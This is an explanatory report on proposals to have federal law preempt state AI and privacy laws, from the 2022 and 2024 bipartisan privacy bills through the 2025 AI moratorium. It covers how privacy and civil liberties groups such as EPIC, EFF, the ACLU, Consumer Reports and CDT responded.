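# Privacy and civil liberties groups on tying preemption of state AI laws to a federal privacy law

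## How federal law can override state privacy and AI laws

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence or on how companies may use personal data. Congress has passed separate privacy laws for fields such as health, banking and credit reports, and states have filled much of the gap. By August 2025, at least nineteen states had a comprehensive privacy law, one that covers personal data across most of the economy, according to *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Some states also regulate AI. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows Congress to override, or preempt, such state laws, and since 2022 Congress has considered doing so for privacy, for AI and for both at once.

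Business groups mostly want federal law to override state privacy and AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told House members in 2024 that a "patchwork" of differing state privacy laws would confuse consumers and might be impossible for small firms to comply with. Privacy and civil liberties groups mostly object, and five of them are most relevant here. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in Washington, litigates and lobbies on privacy and civil liberties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in San Francisco, defends civil liberties online. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) works on all constitutional rights, and surveillance and algorithms are among its many subjects. Consumer Reports tests products and campaigns for consumers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, works on civil rights in technology policy. All five think federal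 law should set a minimum that states may exceed, but they differ on whether a strong enough federal law could ever justify limiting the states.

### One state ban under different federal rules

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets companies sell a person's location data if the person consents, and one state bans the sale altogether. In comments to a House privacy working group in 2025, EPIC noted that states had already begun to ban sales of geolocation data.

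If the federal law is a floor, companies nationwide must at least obtain consent, and the state can keep its stricter ban. If the federal law is a ceiling, states may not exceed its standard, so the state loses its ban and its residents have only the consent rule.

The outcome is less certain under conflict preemption, which displaces a state law only where it conflicts with federal law, and which applies even if Congress wrote no preemption clause. The clearest conflict arises when nobody can obey both laws. Here a company can obey both by not selling in that state, because the federal law permits sales without requiring them. But courts also find a conflict where a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Supreme Court held that a state negligence suit over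 a missing airbag conflicted with that choice. A data broker fighting the location ban could similarly argue that the ban takes away a decision Congress meant to leave to the individual. The broker might well lose, since the Court sets a high threshold for such claims. Congress can rule out this argument by writing that stronger state protection does not count as a conflict, as the Online Privacy Act of 2023 would have done.

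One of the broadest clauses Congress uses displaces any state law "related to" the subject of the federal act. Such a clause would also displace the ban, and probably other state laws. The Supreme Court has called these clauses "deliberately expansive". It generally applies them to any state law that refers to the federal subject or has a connection with it, cautioning only that effects too "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" might not count. A state register of companies that trade in location data could be displaced even if the federal act contained no register. In *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (June 2026), a group of state attorneys general, consumer protection offices and privacy authorities warned that a clause of this type in that Republican privacy bill could reach data-breach notification laws, statutes that protect the home addresses of judges and police officers, and the privacy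 suits that people have brought under state common law for decades.

A narrower wording displaces only state laws on matters that the federal act "covers". Courts then ask whether the federal law substantially subsumes the subject of the state law. The federal act would still override the location ban, but the register might remain in force.

Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal act leaves in force. If the list included health privacy laws, the general ban would still be preempted, but a narrower state ban on selling records of people's visits to clinics might survive. Such a clause doesn't always protect state-law claims, though. The safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause for common-law liability, and the Court blocked the suit anyway.

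### Where privacy law and AI law overlap

Software that decides who gets a job or a loan uses personal data, so rules about the data tend to overlap with rules about the decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the standard example. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025), the act covered "high-risk" systems that make "consequential decisions" in areas such as housing, employment and health care. It would have required developers and the companies deploying their systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also called for risk management programs, impact assessments and disclosure to consumers.

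None of that took effect. Legislators first delayed the act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it in what Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) called an "11th-hour rewrite". Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14. It removed the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

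The duties that remain under the new act are mostly to give people notice and a chance to object. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must tell people when such technology materially influences a decision about their education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. They can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general enforces them. The act creates no new private right of action, which would let individuals sue a company that breaks the law.

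The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's AI act, is drafted much like a privacy law. It applies to technology that "processes personal data" and takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's comprehensive privacy law of 2021. State privacy laws also cover some uses of AI. Most of the comprehensive ones let people opt out of automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and California's privacy agency voted in July 2025 to adopt rules on automated decision-making under the state's privacy statute. A federal privacy law with a "relating to" clause could therefore override Colorado's AI act, and a federal ban on state AI laws could override part of a state privacy statute.

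### Three ways of joining the subjects

A federal privacy law can displace state AI laws if its wording covers them. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have required large data holders to assess the impact of their algorithms (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It would also have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, so a state rule on algorithm assessments was at risk.

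Congress could also pair a federal privacy law with preemption of state AI laws as a trade. People would gain national privacy rights and states would give up power over AI, though either measure could in principle pass without the other. The trade is hard to judge because the new rights may not replace the protections lost. A right to stop the sale of one's location data, for example, does little for a job applicant whose state can no longer require the employer to test its hiring software for bias. It is also hard to say where the groups stand on the trade. A group may have spent years asking for a federal privacy law and opposing AI preemption without ever addressing whether it would accept one in exchange for the other, so its position has to be inferred.

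Congress or the president can also try to override state AI laws without an accompanying federal privacy law. Republicans proposed this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out in late November that the main attempts since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Preemption without a privacy law is the easiest kind for the groups to oppose, because the public gets no new privacy rights in return.

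### The argument from history

The groups' historical argument is that Congress has normally let states go further than federal law on privacy, so that a ceiling would be a break with practice. EPIC told the House working group that in this area "federal ceiling preemption is an aberration", and named nine statutes that it said allow stronger state protections:

- the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (wiretapping and stored messages)
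- the Right to Financial Privacy Act (government access to bank records)
- the Cable Communications Privacy Act (cable subscribers' data)
- the Video Privacy Protection Act (video rentals)
- the Employee Polygraph Protection Act (lie detectors at work)
- the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (telemarketing)
- the Driver's Privacy Protection Act (motor vehicle records)
- the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (financial institutions)
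- the Fair Credit Reporting Act (credit reports)

EPIC also argued that conflict preemption has been enough for other privacy regimes and that most state privacy laws already share a framework. If Congress set a floor higher than those laws, it said, a company that met the federal standard would also meet the state ones, and states would have little reason to add requirements until technology changed. On AI, where states are still trying out approaches, EPIC likewise asked Congress for a floor that states could exceed.

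The Congressional Research Service largely agrees about the record, finding that the main federal privacy statutes generally set minimum standards that states can exceed. Two of them expressly protect stricter state laws. Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, a federal regulator decides whether a state law gives greater protection, and the health privacy law HIPAA preserves state rules that are "more stringent". Gramm-Leach-Bliley requires banks to let customers opt out before their data is shared with third parties, but California and Vermont go further and require banks to have customers opt in.

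The Fair Credit Reporting Act is the weak example on EPIC's list. Its preemption section, in the U.S. Code (2011), begins with a floor that lets states regulate information on consumers except where their laws are inconsistent with the act. But the next subsection forbids states to impose any "requirement or prohibition" on a list of subjects, including the information in credit reports, the duties of banks and others who supply it, and the deadlines for handling disputes. Congress enacted only the floor in 1970 and added the list in 1996. The 1996 text would have let states pass more protective laws again from 2004, but in 2003 Congress removed that exception and made the limits permanent, a precedent relevant to any proposal for temporary preemption.

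The scope of the list is disputed. In its interpretive rule *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that the list displaces nearly all state law on credit reporting. The rule is not legally binding, and it reverses the bureau's 2022 position. Three federal appeals courts have read the list narrowly. One of them, the Ninth Circuit, upheld a Nevada law that requires debt collectors to notify debtors and wait sixty days before reporting a medical debt, because the federal act does not address when a collector must report.

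The dispute is over a few words in the act, which bars state rules "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" particular sections, each "relating to" a topic. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), a case about towed cars, the Supreme Court held that "with respect to" had "massively" limited another preemption clause, and the appeals courts cited that decision. The bureau answers that the phrase narrowed the towing statute only because it added a second condition there, and that the narrow reading gives "relating to" no effect. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *What the CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong* that the broad reading makes the section numbers pointless, as the First Circuit concluded. So far, the courts have the stronger argument. Yet even the center, which wants the narrow reading, accepts that these parts of the act displace more protective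 state laws. EPIC's description is accurate for state limits on how employers and lenders use credit reports, but not for the subjects on the list.

EPIC had reason to leave the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 off its list, because the act sets a fairly hard ceiling on state law. It supersedes any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except for rules against falsity or deception. It preserves general state law such as trespass, contract and tort. A state therefore cannot use a law aimed at email to ban honest but unwanted marketing email.

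The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, offers an explanation in *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so a sender cannot easily tell which state's law applies, whereas a home phone number identified a state in 1991, when Congress wrote the telemarketing law. This is a problem for the historical argument, because websites and apps are often more like email than like the telephone of 1991 in this respect. EPIC would presumably reply with its argument about a shared framework, that a company that meets the strictest common standard does not need to know where each user lives.

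The children's online privacy law, COPPA, falls somewhere between. EPIC did not list it, but the state officials who wrote to Congress in June 2026 cited it as a successful floor. COPPA bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same conduct under federal law. Unlike Gramm-Leach-Bliley and HIPAA, it has no clause protecting stricter state laws, so its effect on them depends on how courts read "inconsistent", and courts have split. Only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce COPPA. The Ninth Circuit has nonetheless let parents and children sue under state law over conduct that also violates the act, while district courts elsewhere have held that such suits are inconsistent with Congress's choice of enforcers. This loose wording is a risk for groups that care about the right to sue as much as the rules themselves.

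EPIC is right about what Congress has usually done, though "aberration" is too strong for a practice that includes credit reporting and commercial email. A bigger limit on the argument is that each of these statutes governs a single sector or type of data. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, and the bills for one differ in how they treat state law. The Online Privacy Act of 2023 would have set a floor. A 2019 draft would have displaced every state law related to data privacy or security except breach notification laws. The two bills that drew bipartisan support, in 2022 and 2024, would have displaced the state laws they covered, with a long list of exceptions.

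## 2022 to April 2025: privacy bills that would also have reached state AI laws

Both bipartisan privacy bills would have given companies one national standard in place of most state privacy law, in exchange for stronger public protections than nearly any state had passed. The first, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022, would have limited data collection to what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide something a person had asked for, or to serve a purpose listed in the bill. It would have barred discriminatory uses of personal data and let people sue for actual damages over many violations. Its AI provisions would have required companies to evaluate any algorithm they used for a "consequential decision", and the largest data holders to write formal impact assessments.

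The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved ADPPA 53 to 2. According to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, a commentary that favored the bill, California officials then lobbied hard against its preemption clause. The state's privacy agency voted to oppose the bill and called it a "Trojan horse". House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, sided with them and insisted that states keep the power to respond to new technology. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was also holding out for changes, and the bill never got a floor vote.

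On substance, California had the weaker case. EPIC, CDT and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the bill with California's privacy law on 25 points and found the bill stronger on 14, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. EPIC supported the bill largely for this reason, though it would have preferred a federal floor that states could exceed. The tally counts minor and major points equally, but Brookings found few privacy experts outside California who thought the state's law was stronger.

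California had a better argument about future protections. Its privacy agency could keep updating its rules, and state law already required it to write rules on automated decision-making, including a right to opt out. ADPPA did not include that right. If ADPPA had passed, companies could have argued in court that its provisions on algorithms preempted the rules the agency adopted in 2025.

### What APRA offered

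Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a successor to ADPPA, on April 7, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). APRA borrowed much of its text from the earlier bill.

Its central rule was data minimization. A company could have collected, used or transferred data only as far as was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to provide what the person had requested, or for a listed purpose. A flashlight app, for example, could not have collected its users' location, even if its privacy policy disclosed the practice. Most state laws are much looser. As EPIC has explained, they let a company collect data for any purpose named in its privacy policy, which hardly anyone reads.

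The Federal Trade Commission, state officials and individuals could all have enforced the act, but individuals would have had only a limited right to sue. Some state laws offer them more, such as statutory damages, fixed sums that a person can win without proving a financial loss.

On algorithms, APRA would have banned discriminatory uses of data, required impact assessments from large data holders and let people opt out of having an algorithm make consequential decisions about them. In *Unclear Protections in the American Privacy Rights Act Not Worth Broad Preemption* (2024), Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, found these rules "thoughtful and praiseworthy" in many respects but full of gaps. Companies would have had to audit for bias and harm to minors, but not for other harms, and would not have had to tell people that they had lost an opportunity because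 of an algorithm, or explain why. The bill left the opt-out vague, and the Federal Trade Commission could have issued only informal guidance on it.

Preemption made these gaps matter more. The bill's exceptions to preemption included general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws and laws on health information, but the bill might still have prevented states from filling gaps in the federal rules on algorithms. Colorado's current AI act, for example, requires the kind of explanation that Brookman found missing from APRA.

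### How the groups divided

EPIC (2024) gave APRA conditional support in an April 17 letter to the committee. It praised the data minimization rules and accepted that "compromise is necessary", but repeated that it would prefer a floor. EPIC wrote that if the bill was to preempt state laws, it had to be stronger than all of them and able to withstand changes in technology. Meeting that standard had become harder since 2022, because over a dozen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. Maryland had just adopted a data minimization standard modeled on ADPPA's.

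EPIC proposed a waiver like the one in the Clean Air Act. A state could escape preemption by showing that its law protected people's privacy more than the federal privacy law did. This would be a compromise between a federal floor and a federal ceiling, but an administration hostile to state regulation could refuse to grant the waivers.

CDT was warmer toward APRA. Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, told the committee in *Testimony of Samir C. Jain* (2024) that the draft was a "sound framework" and asked for refinements, such as stricter rules for data brokers. His written testimony did not discuss preemption. CDT evidently did not consider the preemption clause a reason to reject the draft, though it would be a stretch to say that CDT approved of the clause.

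Consumer Reports was more skeptical. It wrote in *Discussion Draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA)* (2024) that the bill's protections were "not robust enough" to justify preemption, and that replacing state law with them would be "a bad deal for consumers at this time". Its main complaint was about online advertising. The draft classed data about people's browsing across websites as sensitive, which seemed to rule out using it for targeted ads, but it also gave people a right to opt out of targeted ads. If such ads were legal, the bill was weaker than ADPPA. Consumer Reports still supported the negotiations and hoped the problems would be fixed. A year later it said it had "opposed" the bill, though its 2024 letter had not put its position that bluntly.

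Brookman also worried that any mistakes in a federal law would last a long time, because Congress had been failing to pass a privacy law for nearly twenty-five years, while California revised its own almost every year. That record is a good reason to demand a very strong bill before accepting limits on state laws. But it is also a reason for some urgency, since people in most states had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, and Brookman admitted to being "very torn".

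In June 2024, EFF told Congress that it opposed APRA and saw no reason to trade strong state laws for weaker national protection. One of its examples was California's Delete Act, which EFF and its allies had campaigned for and which gives people an easy way to have data brokers erase their records. APRA would have replaced that law with something weaker.

### The coalition letter of June 17, 2024

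The ACLU, EFF, Consumer Reports and dozens of other groups set out the case against the preemption clause in *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA's Approach to Preemption* (2024). They pointed to a long list of state and local laws that the bill might displace, including these:

| Law | What the signatories feared losing |
|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Impact assessments for AI used in consequential decisions |
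| California's draft rules on automated decisions | Notice, an opt-out and access to the data used |
| Illinois' biometric privacy act | Only three grounds for disclosing biometric data, against seven in APRA |
| Maine's internet privacy law | Limits on what internet providers do with browsing history |
| Massachusetts' data security rules | Specific duties, such as firewalls and access controls |
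| New York City's tenant privacy law | Destruction of keyless-entry data after 90 days |
| California, Illinois and New York laws on reproductive health care | Bans on complying with certain out-of-state demands for data |

The signatories argued that APRA might displace state laws against algorithmic discrimination, even though it spared state civil rights laws. The impact assessments in APRA and in Colorado's act went beyond civil rights, so a court might decide that the exception did not apply. States also could not count on the usual presumption that Congress does not mean to displace their laws, because the Supreme Court has held that the presumption does not apply where a statute has an express preemption clause.

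The signatories described these effects as risks, using the words "could" and "potentially". Supporters of the 2022 bill, ADPPA, had read its similar clause much more narrowly. Brookings thought ADPPA would not have affected California's reproductive health law, because the bill did not deal with government access to data. It is unknown which reading courts would have adopted for APRA. The letter's safest claim is that states and companies would have spent years litigating the question.

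The groups that signed the letter agreed only on preemption. Many took no position on the rest of APRA, and the letter cited the bill's "significant anti-discrimination provisions" as a reason. The ACLU's signature is therefore evidence that it opposed the preemption clause as drafted, but not that it opposed the whole bill. EPIC and CDT did not sign.

### The redraft and the cancelled vote

Three days later, the committee's leaders posted a new draft without the section on civil rights and algorithms, which had contained those anti-discrimination provisions and the impact assessments, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). They also removed the opt-out from algorithmic decisions, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024). The new draft exempted data that stays on a person's device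 from the minimization rules and the right to sue. Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) suggested that the cuts to the algorithm rules may have been meant to satisfy Steve Scalise, the House majority leader.

The bill then lost the support of the groups that had been most willing to compromise. On June 25 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2024), the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU sent the committee a letter that EPIC, CDT and dozens of others also signed. They wrote that "the bill should not advance" unless the committee restored the provisions. Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder* reported that CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told members to oppose this version. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called it "worse than no bill".

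EFF and Consumer Reports did not sign this letter, so of the five main groups only the ACLU signed both. The split is consistent with what the groups had written in April. EPIC and CDT would accept some preemption if the federal protections were strong, and they withdrew their support when the protections were weakened.

The redraft may have made state AI laws safer from preemption. If the bill still displaced only the laws that its own provisions covered, a bill with no rules on algorithms gave companies less of an argument against Colorado's act. The groups did not make this point in their June 25 letter. They were concerned that people in every other state would lose a federal protection against discriminatory software, and few of those states had a law like Colorado's.

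The committee was due to vote on APRA on June 27. Five minutes before the start, a Republican staff member announced that the session was off, according to *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, from IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers. The bill did not advance after that. In *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024), the Leadership Conference presented the cancellation as a response to civil rights groups. Republican opposition was probably the bigger cause. Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson had met the committee's Republicans the night before without McMorris Rodgers, and many of those members disliked the private right of action. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business associations also wanted the bill stopped, complaining that it would create more than ten new grounds for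 private lawsuits.

### The 2025 request for information

The next attempt at a federal privacy law began in February 2025, when Brett Guthrie, the new chair of Energy and Commerce, set up a privacy working group. The Center for American Progress (2025) pointed out that all its members were Republicans. On February 21 the group asked the public for advice in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025). One question was how a federal privacy law should account for state AI frameworks, including rules on automated decisions, which was close to asking whether it should preempt state AI laws.

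Of the privacy groups most relevant here, only EPIC addressed the question directly, asking for a floor on AI as well as on privacy. EPIC also hardened its general position, writing that a weak law that locked in the status quo would be "worse than passing no law at all". When EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded 19 state privacy laws that year, they gave eight an F and none an A, which helps explain why EPIC had been willing to give up state laws in exchange for a strong federal one.

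EFF, Consumer Reports and CDT did not answer the AI question directly, so their views have to be inferred from what they wrote about preemption in general.

EFF's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Response to the Energy and Commerce Committee Privacy Working* (2025) asked Congress to override state laws only where they conflict with the federal one. It said a bill should "at the very least" spare more kinds of state law, such as biometric privacy laws and laws that set up privacy agencies. This fallback list omits state AI laws, but the omission should not count as consent to preempting them, because EFF's main request would protect any state AI law that did not conflict with the federal act.

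Consumer Reports, in *Request for Information to Explore Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025), also wanted preemption only where obeying the state law would break the federal one. It said a very strong federal law could "in theory" justify broader preemption, but it doubted that Congress could write such a law or would return to fix it. It cited Europe as a warning, where efforts to update the 2016 privacy regulation had stalled and people still faced constant cookie banners.

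The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) came closest to stating the conditions on which it would accept broader preemption. In its *Request for Information on Federal Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025), CDT ruled out anything beyond conflict preemption unless the federal law had strong protections, including data minimization, civil rights safeguards and assessments of algorithms. Even then, it said, states should keep the power to legislate in particular areas, such as civil rights and unfair business practices. A state law against biased hiring software would seem to fall within those areas, but CDT did not say so.

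Three think tanks that favor lighter regulation each gave a different answer. TechFreedom wanted the privacy law to preempt state AI frameworks outright. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2025) argued that one state's rules end up binding everyone because companies offer AI services nationwide, and that states lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warned against combining privacy and AI in one law. It advised Congress to pass a privacy law first and deal with AI later, but also to clearly preempt state laws on automated decisions. If Congress put that preemption in the privacy law, people would lose their state protections before any federal AI rules existed, and Congress might never get to the AI law.

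In its *Comments Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce Regarding Data Privacy*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) wanted to keep AI policy out of the privacy law. But it also wanted to preempt all state privacy rules, and many state rules on automated decisions are in privacy statutes. ITIF opposed data minimization and a private right of action, so it was asking for the preemption in the 2022 bargain without the parts that had persuaded EPIC and CDT to consider it.

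IAPP's *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House privacy working group* (2025) examined 45 public comments and counted 35 for a privacy ceiling, nine for a floor and six for neither. Those counts total 50, not 45, so they are only a rough guide. Only 20% of commenters supported preemption on AI. The other 80% either opposed it or did not mention it, so it is unclear how many would have supported it if asked.

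### Does the patchwork cost too much?

The main argument for a ceiling is the cost of complying with many different laws. ITIF estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, those laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used the trillion-dollar figure too.

The estimate was for a situation that did not yet exist, since only 19 states had comprehensive laws in March 2025. It also includes costs to business but not benefits to consumers. ITIF separately estimated that a federal law as strict as California's or Europe's would cost $122 billion a year, and a lighter one $6 billion. The $116 billion difference is close to the patchwork estimate of a little over $100 billion a year, so by ITIF's own figures, loosening the rules would save companies about as much as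 unifying them. A single national law strong enough to satisfy EPIC would therefore deliver only part of the savings ITIF has in mind.

Consumer Reports replied that complying with slightly different state laws "has proved to be workable in practice". Software vendors such as OneTrust sell tools that let a company apply different data settings in different states. A company can also avoid most compliance problems by sharing only the data it needs to serve its customers.

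This is plausible for websites, but the evidence is thin. Consumer Reports gave no figures for compliance costs, and compliance can be workable but still expensive. In the same comments, it noted that most states with privacy laws had never brought an enforcement action, and that many companies seemed to be ignoring legally binding opt-out signals. Companies may find the patchwork manageable partly because they aren't fully complying with it. EPIC's observation that most state laws share a framework is a better answer to the trillion-dollar estimate, because it suggests that each additional law costs less to comply with than the one before.

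Neither side had much evidence about state AI laws, which in April 2025 were too new for anyone to have measured their costs. ITIF's estimates are for privacy laws, and TechFreedom and ICLE did not estimate the cost of differing AI laws. Jung complained of "conflicting obligations" but did not name two states whose AI rules a company could not both obey, and most of the detailed examples came from California. On the other side, a tool that changes a website's data settings by state will not help a company test its hiring software for bias.

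The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, suggested in its reply overriding state AI laws without waiting for a privacy law. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) urged the working group on April 3 to consider a pause in AI regulation. In the House, Guthrie soon supported a moratorium on state AI laws.

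## May 2025 to mid-2026: overriding state AI laws without a privacy law

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, which contained neither a federal privacy law nor federal rules for AI companies. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, IAPP reported.

The moratorium in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* predicted that they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

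The definition of an automated decision system was very broad, covering any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that "issues a simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to materially influence or replace a human decision. A landlord's tenant score built with ordinary statistics would have qualified, even if nobody would call it AI.

States could have kept enforcing criminal penalties and laws that help companies adopt AI, such as those that remove legal obstacles or speed up permits. The drafters apparently also meant to spare laws that treat AI like any other technology, but they joined the exception's conditions with an "and", so a law seemed to qualify only if its main purpose was to ease the use of AI and it also put no special requirements on AI. An ordinary consumer protection law fails the first condition. A state could have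 replied that such a law does not regulate AI, but it might have had to persuade a court.

### Effects on state privacy laws

Cantwell expected most of each state privacy law to survive the moratorium, but not the parts on automated decisions. Seventeen states let people opt out of profiling, which usually means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things like a person's health, finances or behavior. Those states also require companies to assess risky uses of data, including profiling. The moratorium threatened the opt-out right because an opt-out from profiling restricts an automated decision system almost by definition.

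California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2025), told the House committee that the moratorium threatened its planned rules on automated decisions, and asked Congress for a federal baseline that states could exceed.

More than a hundred organizations, including the privacy and civil liberties groups EPIC and CDT, made the point more briefly in a May 19 letter to the House, which the National Consumer Law Center published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They warned that states would lose protections for children's privacy but gave no example, and a plain limit on collecting children's data would probably have survived the moratorium. Consumer Reports made a stronger argument by pointing to the protections on automated decisions in most state privacy laws. At least one supporter of the moratorium, NAIA, asked the committee to extend it to state data privacy laws generally.

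### The Senate's changes and the vote

Senate rules restrict non-budget provisions in this kind of bill, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). That is probably why Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. His first version would have denied states that regulate AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A later version would have denied them access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

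The groups also opposed this version. In a second joint letter (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025), EPIC, CDT and more than a hundred others called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and said that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. CDT's Eric Null argued that even a narrower ban would make states choose between getting communities online and protecting residents from AI (CDT, 2025). Writing for the ACLU, Venzke (2025) told senators that the group would count their votes on removing the moratorium in its ratings of members of Congress. He also pointed out that seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium.

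On June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticized the moratorium, that would have shortened it from ten years to five. Blackburn wanted to protect laws on child sexual abuse material and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers imitations of an artist's voice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes the new text, which gave examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep. The examples included laws on child online safety and on a person's name, image or voice, but not privacy laws. To qualify, a law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

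EPIC (2025) objected that this test could defeat the exemption, since many laws against AI-driven harms necessarily burden AI more than other technologies. LawAI, a legal think tank, also thought the exemption would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and expected a lot of litigation. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, countered that generally applicable laws remained exempt and that the compromise simply named a few of them. EPIC had the better reading. Tennessee could have argued that the ELVIS Act treats real and simulated voices alike, but an opt-out from profiling applies only to automated processing and would have been much harder to defend.

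Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. According to Axios (2025), she said the language could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, and that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as a children's safety bill and "an online privacy framework". Around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins that removed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

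### Would a federal privacy law have changed the groups' minds?

Blackburn objected to blocking state AI laws before Congress had passed federal protections, and she named a privacy law as one of them. Her objection did not rule out pairing the two, so the 99–1 vote is weak evidence of how the Senate would treat a package of federal privacy rights and AI preemption.

The groups' statements mix two objections: that Congress offered nothing in return for preemption, and that states should be able to exceed federal law whatever Congress offers. A strong enough federal privacy or AI law could resolve only the first.

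EFF came closest to ruling out a trade. In May, it wrote that many of its arguments against overriding stronger state privacy laws also applied to AI, and that states respond to new problems faster than Congress does. EFF supports some state AI bills and opposes others, and it called Colorado's 2024 act "far from perfect", so it was defending the states' power to legislate rather than any particular law.

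Consumer Reports made both objections. When the House text appeared, it complained that Congress had failed to deal with new harms to consumers and now wanted to stop states from doing so. After the vote, it criticized the lack of "any alternative protections" but also said future federal legislation should complement state laws instead of undermining them.

EPIC likewise called the moratorium misguided "especially with no federal rules in place". The word "especially" implies that EPIC would have had some objection even with federal rules. In the two joint letters they signed, EPIC and CDT asked for "meaningful federal protections" and for states to keep the ability to lead.

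CDT said there was "no acceptable version" of a moratorium, which would block state laws without replacing them, but it seemed open to a deal that included a strong federal privacy law. That spring, it had told the House working group that such a law might justify more than conflict preemption. Its newsletter's defense of state action as necessary "in the absence of Congressional action" is consistent with that position. The ACLU's letter is harder to interpret. Venzke wrote that the states' work would be a foundation for "eventual federal legislation", but did not say whether state laws should survive that legislation.

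Four weeks after the vote, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, testified at a Senate hearing on online privacy chaired by Blackburn. His testimony, *Statement of Alan Butler* (2025), repeated EPIC's historical argument against ceilings and its view that conflict preemption is enough. He added that states have many laws on particular kinds of records, such as those held by employers, libraries, schools and insurers, and that these would "significantly complicate" any ceiling. Congress would have to override them or write a long list of exceptions, as it did in the 2022 and 2024 bills. Like Brookman at Consumer Reports, he warned that Congress might not keep a federal standard up to date.

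Butler described state privacy laws as weak but improving. Sixteen states had largely copied a Virginia law that the technology industry favored, but in 2025 no state passed that model and ten introduced bills with strong data minimization rules. Oregon banned the sale of precise location data. These changes make a bargain like the 2022 bill less attractive to EPIC.

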